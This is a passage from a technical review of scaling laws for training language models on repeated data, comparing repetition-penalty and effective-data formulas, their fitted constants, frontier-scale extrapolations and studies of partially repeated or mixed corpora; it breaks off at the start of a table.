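Lovelace and colleagues fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to 60 single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss of their multi-epoch runs as though every repeated token were new. The actual loss was higher, and the gap grew faster than linearly with the number of repeats. The gap was also wider for larger models and smaller corpora.

In the effective-data law, repeated tokens count for less and less. Here they count in full, and a separate penalty raises the loss. The simplest version has one new constant, P:

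L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

The penalty is zero at one epoch and increases in proportion to both the number of repeats and the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. The full version has four new constants:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

If δ is above 1, each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before. The other two exponents set how fast the penalty grows with model size and shrinks with more unique text. The penalty covers all the ways repeated text is worse than fresh text, including ordinary diminishing returns as well as overfitting.

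The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters, including embeddings, and were trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb for up to 16 epochs. The multi-epoch runs used only 25 million to 500 million parameters and 50 million to 800 million unique tokens. With standard training settings, the baseline constants are E = 1.8383, A = 216.58, α = 0.2999, B = 4964.42 and β = 0.4274. In the one-parameter version, P = 0.02305. In the four-parameter version, P = 3.271×10⁻⁷, δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.6355. The two values of P are not comparable because the second depends heavily on the exponents.

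### A worked case: 250 million parameters, 200 million tokens

For a model with 250 million parameters, E and the size term add up to 2.49 nats however long it trains. The table applies the four-parameter law to this model trained on 200 million unique tokens. The last two columns give effective data, first under the penalty law and then under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula with R* = 15 and without its discount for excess parameters.

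| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Data term plus penalty | Held-out loss | Effective data, penalty law | Effective data, R* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.90 | 0.20B | 0.20B |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 3.55 | 0.40B | 0.39B |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.30 | 0.73B | 0.74B |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 3.21 | 0.98B | 1.32B |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 3.27 | 0.81B | 1.76B |
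| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 3.41 | 0.55B | 2.10B |

The two laws nearly agree up to four epochs. The loss is lowest near eight epochs, where the corpus is equivalent to about 4.9 times as much fresh text. Beyond that point, the penalty grows faster than the data term shrinks. Training for seven or nine epochs instead raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats, but doubling from eight epochs to 16 loses the equivalent of 430 million fresh tokens and leaves the model slightly worse than after three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of 0.014 nats in the penalty at eight epochs, about a tenth of the penalty itself.

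With the one-parameter version, the best number of epochs follows directly. It is the point where one more epoch lowers the data term by exactly as much as it raises the penalty:

R = (βB·U^(1−β)/(PN))^(1/(1+β))

This gives 8.4 epochs for the same model and corpus. Doubling the model's size cuts the best number of epochs by almost 40%, while doubling the unique text raises it by about a third. The amount of unique text has less effect in the four-parameter version, where ten times as much raises the best number of epochs only about 1.6-fold. Yang and colleagues found a similar spread, from 9 to 14 epochs, over a tenfold range of corpus sizes.

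The safe number of epochs depends on the size of the model. On the same 200 million tokens, a model with 25 million parameters would have a penalty of only 0.02 nats after 16 epochs and would still be improving, while a model with 1 billion parameters would reach its lowest loss after three or four epochs.

### How well the penalty fits

The effective-data law explains 58% of the variation in loss across the 81 multi-epoch runs, while the one-parameter penalty explains 95% and the four-parameter penalty 99%. The simplest version of the effective-data law also has one constant for repetition, so the one-parameter penalty's advantage over it doesn't come from extra flexibility. The ranking was the same when Lovelace and colleagues repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered corpus, and the one-parameter P changed by only 5%.

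The penalty also fits Muennighoff and colleagues' C4 runs of up to 64 epochs better than the effective-data law does, explaining 94% to 96% of the variation in the multi-epoch runs, against 84% to 87%. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, so the result tests only the form of the law, although they call it a true test of generalisation. Refitting reduced P in the one-parameter version to 0.0029, an eighth of its value on FineWeb, and δ from 1.675 to 1.04, so damage in the C4 runs grows almost in proportion to the number of repeats. A developer therefore can't use constants fitted to one training setup to choose the number of epochs in another.

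Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, instead models overfitting with a term that grows with model size and shrinks with unique data, and caps the total loss at that of a model that has learned nothing. That term doesn't depend on the number of epochs, so the formula can represent overfitting from too large a model but not from training for too long. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, compared Bryant's formula and one other alternative with the four-parameter penalty, and found that the penalty generally fitted best.

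### Training what each law recommends

A law that fits existing runs well can still lead to a poor choice of model, so Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law predicted would be best for a given corpus and compute budget. The Chinchilla law in this comparison treats every repeated token as new. The table gives each model and its held-out loss, converted from perplexity (e raised to the loss).

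| Unique tokens, compute | Chinchilla | Effective-data law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M, 5×10^18 FLOP | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 3.23 | 500M, 7 epochs: 3.17 | 700M, 5 epochs: 3.13 |
| 500M, 1×10^19 FLOP | 390M, 8 epochs: 2.94 | 550M, 6 epochs: 2.93 | 700M, 5 epochs: 2.92 |
| 500M, 2×10^19 FLOP | 700M, 10 epochs: 3.02 | 950M, 7 epochs: 2.96 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 2.88 |

The penalty law's choice had the lowest loss each time, 0.01 to 0.09 nats below the effective-data law's choice. In the last row, its choice was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which reached a perplexity of 17.73, compared with 19.34 and 20.44 for the other laws' choices. This is the most demanding case, because the model is more than four times the size of any in the multi-epoch runs on which the penalty is based. On the same 500 million tokens, following either of the other laws with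 twice the compute produced a worse model.

The penalty law's models also had the best average on 19 language tasks, but that evidence is weaker. When the researchers repeated the training run for the 700-million-parameter model on 500 million tokens, its task average worsened from 1.30 to 1.36 bits per byte, erasing its lead over the other two. Its perplexity hardly changed, from 18.48 to 18.52.

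Lovelace and colleagues conclude that, past a certain budget, it is better to use extra compute on a larger model than on more epochs. That is the least harmful way to use it, but their law predicts that leaving it unused would often give a lower loss. For the 200 million tokens in the worked case, the lowest loss the law predicts at any practical budget is about 3.2 nats, with roughly 300 million parameters, seven epochs and 2.5×10^18 FLOP. With 10^19 FLOP, the best split between model size and epochs gives about 3.4 nats.

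Their trained models show a milder reversal. On 250 million tokens, perplexity rose from 22.91 to 23.13 when compute doubled from 5×10^18 FLOP and the recommended configuration changed to 3 billion parameters and two epochs. On 500 million tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs with 3×10^19 FLOP reached a perplexity of 18.16, worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model trained with two-thirds of the compute. For all three models above 2 billion parameters, the published constants predict a loss 0.04 to 0.08 nats higher than the one measured. The penalty therefore seems to grow too steeply with model size outside the range of the fit, and using it at frontier scale would be riskier still.

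Baron and colleagues reproduced the recipe on 100 million tokens and found the same turning point. Loss reached a minimum of 3.35 nats at about 10^19 FLOP, then rose with more compute. They attribute this partly to keeping training settings fixed while the model and the number of epochs grow. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, makes the rise in loss considerably smaller, so the turning point depends on the training method as well as the corpus.

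### Why the advice on model size reversed

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, a smaller model and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the baseline constants E, A, B, α and β, which describe training on fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted these constants to 54 data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4 rather than to their own models. They then held the constants fixed while they estimated how fast repeated tokens and excess parameters lose value.

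Both studies used C4, but their tokenisation, preprocessing and training code differed. Lovelace and colleagues tested the borrowed constants on Muennighoff's 29 single-epoch runs, which repeat no data. The constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss, while constants fitted directly to those runs explained 99%. Muennighoff and colleagues had also forced α and β to be equal, but this did not cause the poor fit, since a refit with the same restriction did just as well.

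The baseline error distorted the rest of the law. With the refitted constants, R*_N rose from 5.3 to 3,294, so parameters beyond the Chinchilla size lose almost no value. The discount for excess parameters had mostly compensated for the poor baseline. Without that discount, the effective-data law also recommends larger models and fewer epochs than Chinchilla does.

The correction removes the basis for several earlier conclusions, including the ceiling on effective parameters of 6.3 times the Chinchilla size and the argument that Galactica should have been much smaller. The four-epoch result still holds because it doesn't depend on the formula. Repeated tokens also still lose value. With the corrected baseline, accounting for this loss raised the share of variation explained in the multi-epoch runs from 80% to 90%.

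The reanalysis also doesn't overturn the comparison Muennighoff and colleagues ran on 25 billion unique tokens, in which the smaller model, trained for more epochs, did better. The refitted law favours larger models on a corpus of that size, but Lovelace and colleagues trained nothing at that scale to check it. With the constants they fitted to the C4 runs, the penalty law puts the larger model ahead by only about 0.003 nats, while the smaller model was ahead by 0.017 nats in the actual runs. Each model was trained only once, which is too little evidence to settle whether to prefer larger models or more epochs at billions of parameters and tens of billions of tokens. The training runs that support larger models and fewer epochs used corpora of 250 million and 500 million tokens.

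## Why measurements of a repeated token disagree

The dispute over whether to use larger models or more epochs is part of a wider one about what a repeated token is worth. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four epochs make a corpus count as 3.7 times its size at every scale. Two studies from 2026 contradict this, and each other. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, find that repeated tokens lose value as models grow and as the text per parameter grows. Chai and Xiong find that their value rises with tokens per parameter and hardly depends on model size. For a frontier model, three extra passes over the corpus could be worth a fifth of a pass over new text or nearly three such passes, depending on which formula is right.

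### A ceiling that shrinks with scale

Qin and colleagues keep the shape of the effective-data law but let its ceiling vary. R*, the most that repetition can add as a multiple of U, is no longer a constant:

R* = K(U/N)^ρ·N^σ

The fit used models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens with tuned learning rate and weight decay. It gave ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. The 95% intervals are wide, from −0.71 to −0.15 for ρ and from −0.55 to −0.35 for σ. Because both exponents are negative, R* falls when there is more text per parameter and when model and corpus grow together. The table applies the law at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

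| Parameters | R* | Most effective data possible | Share of the text penalty that repetition can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 13.6 | 14.6U | 69% |
| 600M | 4.0 | 5.0U | 50% |
| 7B | 1.5 | 2.5U | 32% |
| 1T | 0.19 | 1.2U | 7% |

Only the first two rows lie within the range of the experiments.

The law divides training into three regimes. A run is compute-bound while more passes over the same text would still lower its loss, and data-bound when only new text would lower it. It is model-bound when the loss has reached E + A/N^α, the minimum for a model of that size, so even unlimited new text would not help. As R* shrinks, the compute-bound regime narrows, and a large model with plenty of text passes almost directly from its first epoch into the data-bound regime.

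Qin and colleagues recommend training until repetition has delivered 90% of R*, which takes 1 + 2.3R* epochs. Near the Chinchilla ratio, their published constants give about six epochs at 3 billion parameters and four at about 9 billion, whereas they state four at 3 billion.

Some variation in R* seems to be real, at least in these runs. When Qin and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its loss, the typical error was 2.8% with a constant R* and 2.0% with a varying one. Multiplying out the fitted formula gives R* = K·U^(−0.42)·N^0.01, so the value of a repeat falls as the corpus grows but barely changes with model size. The negligible effect of model size conflicts with the evidence that larger models overfit sooner on the same text.

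### Two baselines for one run

Suppose a model trains for four epochs on 1 billion tokens. Comparing it with the same model trained once on those tokens shows whether the extra passes helped. Comparing it with the same model trained once on 4 billion fresh tokens shows how much worse repetition is than new text for the same compute. A run can do well in one comparison and badly in the other, and earlier studies did not all use the same one.

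Chai and Xiong made both comparisons. They trained five sizes of model at seven ratios of training tokens to parameters and for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. To find the value of a repeated token, they looked up how much fresh text, U_eq, would have given the same model the same loss in one epoch:

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

If four epochs on 1 billion tokens match one epoch on 3.1 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens are worth 2.1 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.7.

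At 5 training tokens per parameter, η fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or below after eight. At 300 tokens per parameter it fell only to about 0.65. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, roughly follows

R_half = 2.7(D/N)^0.24

The formula gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, slightly above the measured 4.0 to 5.3, and 10.6 epochs at 300.

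For the comparison with fresh text, they define a quantity z and find that it predicts the extra loss from repetition:

z = (R − 1)N/U

extra loss = 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte

Here N includes embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. Bits per byte measures the loss per byte of text instead of per token, so it can compare models that split text differently. The formula explains 96% of the variation in the extra loss. Four epochs at 5 unique tokens per parameter give z = 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.012 bits per byte. Doubling z slightly more than doubles the extra loss.

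The one-parameter penalty of Lovelace and colleagues also multiplies z by a constant, P. Two groups with different corpora and training methods therefore described the harm from repetition in nearly the same way. The formula also explains why η rises with tokens per parameter. More tokens per parameter reduce both the harm from repetition and the benefit of fresh text, but they reduce the harm much faster.

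### Opposite size trends from the same formula

Whether larger models tolerate repetition less depends on what else changes with their size. If the corpus stays the same, z grows in proportion to N. If the corpus grows with the model, z hardly moves. Chai and Xiong tested three designs on web text:

| Held fixed | Model sizes | Result as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens, U = 1B | 127M to 2B | Best number of epochs falls from 15 to 4 |
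| Unique tokens per parameter, U/N = 2.5 | 23M to 1.2B | Best number of epochs stays between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Training tokens per parameter, D/N = 20, half of them from a subset seen eight times | 45M to 1.2B | Cost of repetition falls from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

Xue and colleagues found that repetition hurts larger T5 models more, but they held the corpus fixed. A developer who gathers more text for each larger model should not expect the same decline. Repetition was more harmful for code than for web text. With U/N fixed, the best number of epochs for code fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

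The runs on 1 billion tokens contradict Qin and colleagues' law most directly. Under that law, a repeated token has a value of about 0.88 after four epochs at any of these model sizes, but Chai and Xiong's estimate falls from 0.81 at 59 million parameters to 0.59 at 1 billion parameters.

The runs with U/N fixed are also evidence against the four-parameter penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. With its standard constants, the penalty predicts that the best number of epochs falls from about 17 to 5 across those models, but on web text it stayed near four. The difference in training methods could explain why the best number of epochs was lower than predicted, but it doesn't easily explain why that number stayed nearly constant across the models.

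Chai and Xiong's finding that model size hardly affects R_half may hold only for small models. Embeddings make up 53% of their smallest model on the grid and 15% of their largest. Because z counts embeddings, this drop alone reduces the harm from repetition by about 47% between the two, at the same number of epochs and tokens per parameter. The benefit of fresh text falls by about 40% over the same range, so the two changes nearly cancel. In models with many billions of parameters, embeddings are a negligible share. If the formula still held, the harm from repetition would stop falling while the benefit of fresh text kept shrinking, and a repeated token would lose value as models grew. Qin and colleagues report the same trend but attribute it to a different cause.

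Chai and Xiong's fit falls between the two earlier laws on how to divide compute when the corpus is fixed. Under this fit, model size and epochs should each grow roughly as the square root of compute until the loss stops improving. For 500 million unique tokens, that happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. The exact split matters little up to that point. Ignoring the effect of repetition altogether leads to models up to a fifth smaller, but raises the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

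### How a fitted law can mislead

None of this explains why one study finds that the value of a repeated token falls as tokens per parameter increase, while the other finds that it rises. The studies define the ratio differently, since Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens, but the two definitions are proportional for a given number of epochs, so the results do conflict. Part of the conflict probably comes from how each study converts a loss into an equivalent amount of fresh text.

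This conversion is very sensitive to small changes in loss where the loss curve is flat. In one of Chai and Xiong's runs, a model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached 1.0308 bits per byte. One pass over 50 billion fresh tokens gave 1.0296. They estimate that a repeated token was worth 0.85 of a fresh one, but shifting the repeated run's loss by 0.002 bits per byte, about 0.2%, can move that estimate as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

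Qin and colleagues convert losses to effective data using a Chinchilla formula fitted to all their one-epoch runs. The formula's typical error is about 4.3% of the loss. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, an error of that size changes the inferred effective data by a factor of about 1.5. The formula's exponent β is also uncertain, since dropping the 15 worst-fitting of 356 runs raised it from 0.30 to 0.44. They acknowledge that any error in the one-epoch fit carries over into their token values.

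Chai and Xiong avoid this by interpolating between actual one-epoch runs of each model. When they used the same runs but inferred token values from a fitted law, the values no longer rose with tokens per parameter. The choice of method can therefore remove a trend, and could plausibly create one.

Effective-data laws cannot represent harm from repetition, which also distorts the fit. When Chai and Xiong fitted such a law to all their runs, β had to rise to 1.04 to match the runs that repetition had made worse, compared with 0.19 when they fitted one-epoch runs alone. The higher β made the law's predictions for fresh text worse too. For one small model, it predicted a loss of 1.79 bits per byte, but the actual loss was 1.28.

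Differences in training method may explain the rest. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Without weight decay, models with little text per parameter overfit badly, which lowers the value of their repeated tokens and makes that value appear to rise with text per parameter. Weight decay reduces overfitting most in those models, so tuning it could flatten or reverse the trend. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, also matters. In a small comparison by Chai and Xiong, the penalty for training for four epochs was 0.011 bits per byte with Muon, which they used for their main runs, and 0.005 with AdamW, which Qin and colleagues used.

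However, tuning the hyperparameters does not make the effective-data form fit better than the four-parameter penalty. Baron and colleagues chose the weight decay and learning rate separately for each combination of model size, corpus and epochs, and found that the penalty outperformed several laws, including Qin and colleagues'. It also outperformed them on held-out runs that used more compute than the runs used for fitting.

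### A theorem about larger datasets

Theory offers some support for the view that more text makes repetition more useful. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They examine how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match R passes over the original. This ratio is effective data divided by U. They write it as E(K, N), where K is the number of epochs and N is the size of the dataset, not of the model. Qin and colleagues misread this and cite the theorem as showing that reuse improves with model size.

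In the simplest case, every combination of inputs varies by at least some minimum amount, λ. When R is much smaller than ln U, the expected error above the unavoidable noise is approximately

(σ²·tr(H)/8λ)·ln(RU)/(RU)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and tr(H) is the sum of the input variances. Only the product RU appears, so a repeated example is worth as much as a new one. When R is much larger than ln U, the error levels off at

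σ²d/(2U)

where d is the number of weights. R has dropped out, so further passes achieve nothing. Setting the one-pass error equal to this limit shows that effective data levels off at about

U·(tr(H)/(4λd))·ln U

The logarithm comes from the learning rate, which is constant during each run. With one pass, the rate has to be high enough to move the weights from their starting point to the answer, but a high rate leaves random error in the final weights. More passes allow a lower rate, which removes that error, but repetition can't average away the noise in the examples themselves.

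The result applies less strongly to language models than the paper's title suggests. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, and Yan and colleagues show that this removes most of the inefficiency of a single pass. The benefit of repetition then has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the dataset. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of parameters, so a larger dataset means more tokens per parameter. The theorem therefore agrees with the rise with tokens per parameter that Chai and Xiong report, but it doesn't address what happens when model and dataset grow together.

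Their experiments with language models, on up to 200 billion repeated tokens, suggest the same. The number of epochs at which gains levelled off grew linearly with the logarithm of the corpus size. The theory gives faster growth, as a power of the dataset size, for inputs that follow Zipf's law, in which a few items are common and most are rare, as with words.

If the ceiling on effective data, as a multiple of U, were proportional to ln U, it would rise by about half as U increased from 1 billion to 20 trillion tokens. In the law of Qin and colleagues, R* instead falls by a factor of more than 60 over the same range.

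### A test at 8.7 billion parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch result, a loss about 0.012 nats higher than with fresh text, provides a check on the newer formulas. The table shows the difference each formula predicts. The calculation for Qin and colleagues' formula uses Muennighoff and colleagues' constants for fresh text, and the calculation for Chai and Xiong's formula assumes 4 bytes per token.

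| Formula | Largest model with repeated data in the fit | Cost of four epochs (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | – | 0.012 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, one parameter | 500M | 0.014 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, complete law | 9B | 0.015 |
| Qin and colleagues | 600M | 0.024 |
| Chai and Xiong | 361M | 0.03 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four parameters | 500M | 0.038 |

Every formula overestimates the harm from repetition, three of them by a factor of two or more. Chai and Xiong consider their figure consistent with the four-epoch result because it is small in bits per byte, but it is almost three times the measured value. The comparison covers only one model, and the studies used different text and training settings, but it gives reason to doubt forecasts of severe damage extrapolated from models below a billion parameters.

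### One trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens, four epochs

A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained for four epochs on 20 trillion unique tokens, processes 80 trillion tokens and uses 4.8×10^26 FLOP. This model is far outside the range of every fit. It is about 110 times the size of Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model, and 1,700 to 2,800 times the size of the largest models in the other three fits. Lovelace and colleagues' constants come either from their own FineWeb runs, with weight decay of 0.1 or 1.0, or from their refit to Muennighoff and colleagues' C4 runs.

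| Law and constants | Effective data after four epochs |
|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, one parameter, C4 | 3.8U (76T) |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R* = 15.4 | 3.7U (75T) |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four parameters, FineWeb, weight decay 1.0 | 3.6U (72T) |
| Chai and Xiong, half-value rule | At least 2.5U (50T) |
| Lovelace and colleagues, one parameter, FineWeb, weight decay 0.1 | 1.3U (26T) |
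| Qin and colleagues | 1.2U (24T) |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four parameters, C4 | Loss 0.07 nats higher than after one epoch |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four parameters, FineWeb, weight decay 0.1 | Loss 0.12 nats higher than after one epoch |

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula pairs 20 trillion tokens with about 1 trillion parameters, so it needs no discount for excess parameters here. At 80 training tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's rule puts the half-value point at 7.7 epochs. Four epochs is below that, so the 60 trillion repeated tokens should be worth at least 30 trillion fresh ones. That minimum assumes that R_half doesn't depend on model size, which is doubtful at this scale.

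The constants matter as much as the form of the law. Under the one-parameter penalty, the standard FineWeb constants give a net gain of 0.001 nats over one epoch, while the C4 constants make the repeated tokens nearly as useful as new ones. The four-parameter version gives either a large loss or a sizable gain, depending mostly on the exponent γ. When model and corpus grow together, the penalty changes as N^(κ(1−γ)). In the standard fit, γ is 0.64, and the penalty grows about 40-fold between 500 million and 1 trillion parameters. With strong weight decay, γ is 1.04, and the penalty shrinks slightly.

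The standard four-parameter result is not credible, because it implies that a model trained for four passes over 20 trillion tokens would be no better than one trained once on about 55 billion. The best number of epochs stayed steady in Chai and Xiong's runs with U/N fixed, and the measured penalty for repetition was small at 8.7 billion parameters. Both results suggest that γ is closer to 1.

A more cautious estimate assumes that the measured increase in loss scales roughly in proportion to z. In the frontier case, z is about a quarter as large, so four epochs would raise the loss by about 0.003 nats compared with fresh text. The effective data is then between 1.6 and 3.0 times U, or about 31 to 59 trillion tokens, depending on whose constants are used for the benefit of fresh text. This range falls between the 24 trillion of Qin and colleagues and the 75 trillion of the effective-data law.

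Apart from the two results that predict harm, the estimates differ much less in loss than in tokens. At this scale the total penalty for limited text is 0.01 to 0.03 nats, so the gap between 24 trillion and 75 trillion effective tokens is about 0.01 nats. The losses of Chai and Xiong's small models vary by roughly that much from one run to the next.

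## Repeating some text more than other text

Developers usually show a model most web text once and repeat the scarce sources they think most useful, whereas these laws assume that the whole corpus is repeated equally often. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, researchers assumed that the smaller sources were good and repeated them six times while training on 1 trillion tokens. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, its developers repeated some web pages 3 to 10 times, depending on how many copies of each they had found online, which they treated as a rough sign of quality.

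An average epoch count hides this unevenness. Suppose that a share f of the training tokens comes from a subset that the model sees r times, and that the rest is new. The average number of epochs is then

R = 1/(1 − f + f/r)

If 10% of the training tokens come from a subset seen 100 times, R, the ratio of total to unique tokens, is only 1.11. Scaling laws for repeating the whole corpus would predict almost no harm at that value, but experiments that repeated only a subset found harm equivalent to wasting up to a third of the compute.

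### A small subset repeated many times

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) provided the first systematic evidence. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of these were new and 10% came from a small repeated subset. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times performed about as well as a model half its size trained without repetition. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one many thousands of times, did little harm. The damage peaked in between, at about the point where the model had memorised the subset.

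Repeating data did the most damage to the models' ability to copy text. The researchers tested this by giving models the same paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. A model can predict the repeats well by copying the earlier text. When only 3% of training tokens were repeated, at the most harmful frequency, some models predicted this text no better than normal models a third of their size, although their overall loss suggested a reduction in effective size of at most 15%.

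Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), using 5 to 80 training tokens per parameter. They again took 10% of the tokens from repeated documents, and varied the number of passes up to 20,000. Loss was highest at about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens for a model with 34 million parameters, and at about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens for one with 344 million. The highest loss in each set of runs was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition.

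They converted this into compute by fitting a curve to runs without repetition and reading off how much compute would have reached the same loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst repetition wasted 19% of the compute for the smallest model and 33% for the largest. The curve rests on six runs, so the percentages are approximate, but they imply that training on the repeated tokens was worse than dropping them, which would have lost only about 10% of the compute.

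The most harmful number of passes falls as models grow:

r_peak = 2.31×10^10/N^0.96

This formula predicts that the damage peaks at about eight passes for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is within the range that developers use. However, it doesn't predict how bad the damage is, and 7 billion parameters is 20 times the size of the largest model tested. At about 62 billion parameters, the predicted peak falls to a single pass and the formula stops making sense. The paper's abstract also overstates the trend by saying that the most harmful amount of repeated data grows faster than compute. In the paper's fit, it grows as C^0.93, which is slightly slower than compute but much faster than the number of training tokens.

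Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage is worst when memorising the subset uses up much of the model's capacity, but later results make this doubtful. If capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter, the estimate used earlier in this report, the most harmful subset for the 344-million-parameter model would fill only about 1% of the model's capacity.

Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest a statistical cause, which they demonstrate with linear regression. Their learner predicts a number from m features, but the number also depends on features it can't see. The effect of those hidden features looks like noise. In fresh examples this noise averages out, but copies of one example all have the same noise, so the learner mistakes it for a pattern. When the repeated subset has many more than m examples, their formula for the avoidable error simplifies to approximately

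s·(m/T)·(1 − f + f·r)

Here T is the number of training examples including copies, and s is the variance of the hidden part. With f at 10%, ten passes nearly double the error. Once the subset has fewer than m examples, the learner can fit it exactly and still have degrees of freedom left for the rest of the data, so repeating an even smaller subset more often does less harm. The error therefore peaks at larger subsets as the learner gains features, as it does in language models with more parameters.

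### Order and spacing

The order of the repeats can matter far more than how unevenly a developer distributes them. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 million to 511 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, keeping the number of passes fixed and changing only their order. Some models read the whole corpus before starting again, while others read each shard (a small slice of the corpus) several times in a row before moving to the next. Repeating each shard in a row raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or about 1.3 nats per token at 4 bytes per token. Shuffling the shards within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

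Consecutive repetition also nearly closed the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text, even though it made the model worse on new text. The gap was likely small because the model had forgotten the early shards by the end of training. Developers often read a small gap as a sign that a model has not overfitted, so the gap could mislead them here.

To test whether it matters how concentrated the repetition is, Chai and Xiong compared two mixtures with the same number of unique tokens and the same number of repeated tokens. In one, half the training tokens came from a subset seen twice. In the other, a third came from a smaller subset seen four times. The second mixture was worse by 0.004 bits per byte, a small but consistent difference across six pairs of runs.

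They also tested nine partly repeated mixtures, all of which did worse than fresh text on web pages, code and books. But the damage was only about a quarter of what their whole-corpus formula implies for the repeated share. Those mixtures used at most 32 passes, well below the counts at which Chudnovsky and colleagues found the most damage.

### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

The repeated text in these experiments was of the same kind as the rest, so repeating it could not teach the model anything that fresh text would not. But a developer who repeats German or mathematics does so because the rest of the mixture contains little of either.

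Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed between 50 million and 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English and measured loss on German. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. At 100 training tokens per parameter, both shares equal about 20 passes. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss.

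Sedova and colleagues contrast these figures with the four-epoch rule and conclude that mixtures tolerate much more repetition than a single source does. But the four-epoch rule is based on comparing repeats with fresh text, whereas the range of 15 to 20 passes marks the lowest loss on a fixed amount of German. By that measure, small models trained on a single source have also done best at 15 epochs or more. Fresh English may well reduce overfitting, but the difference is smaller than a comparison of 4 with 20 suggests. The German result also doesn't account for any harm to the model's English.

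Their formula extends the effective-data law. If h is the share of scarce text, U the number of unique scarce tokens and r = hD/U the number of passes over them, then

D' = (1 − h)D + τU[1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

L = E + A/D'^α + γh

The constant τ sets the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one, and r₁ corresponds to R*. For a fixed model size, the researchers fitted the formula to the first half of training and predicted the second half. It explained 95% of the variation in loss for German and 88% for mathematics, compared with 78% for both when they counted repeats as new text. The formula is less reliable for choosing a mixture. The median run using its recommended share of scarce text wasted 26% of its training tokens compared with the best share. The formula also can't represent the overfitting they observed, because its predicted loss always falls as training continues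 when h is fixed.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, take a similar approach to text of varying quality. They sort web pages into six quality bands and add up what a model learns from each:

I = Σ q·M·log K·(1 − e^(−λr/log K))

L = 3.74/I^0.044

For each band, q is the value of a token, M is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of passes. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on model size. Early passes each add nearly the same amount, but a band can never contribute more than q·M·log K. That limit rises with K, so longer runs can benefit from more passes.

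They fitted the law to 27 runs of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens to within 0.15% on average and 0.96% at worst. But because the exponent is so small, an error of 0.96% in loss corresponds to an error of about 24% in I, so an accurate forecast of loss can still give a poor estimate of what the repeated text was worth.

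### Mathematics tolerates repetition, and Wikipedia does not

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared four specialist sources, each mixed with fresh web text at more than 100 training tokens per parameter. In one experiment, they fixed the amount of unique specialist text and looked for the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on that source. In another, they fixed the total amount of specialist text and replaced some of the unique tokens with repeats to measure how well repetition substitutes for new text.

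| Source | Best number of passes over a fixed amount | Effect of replacing unique text with repeats |
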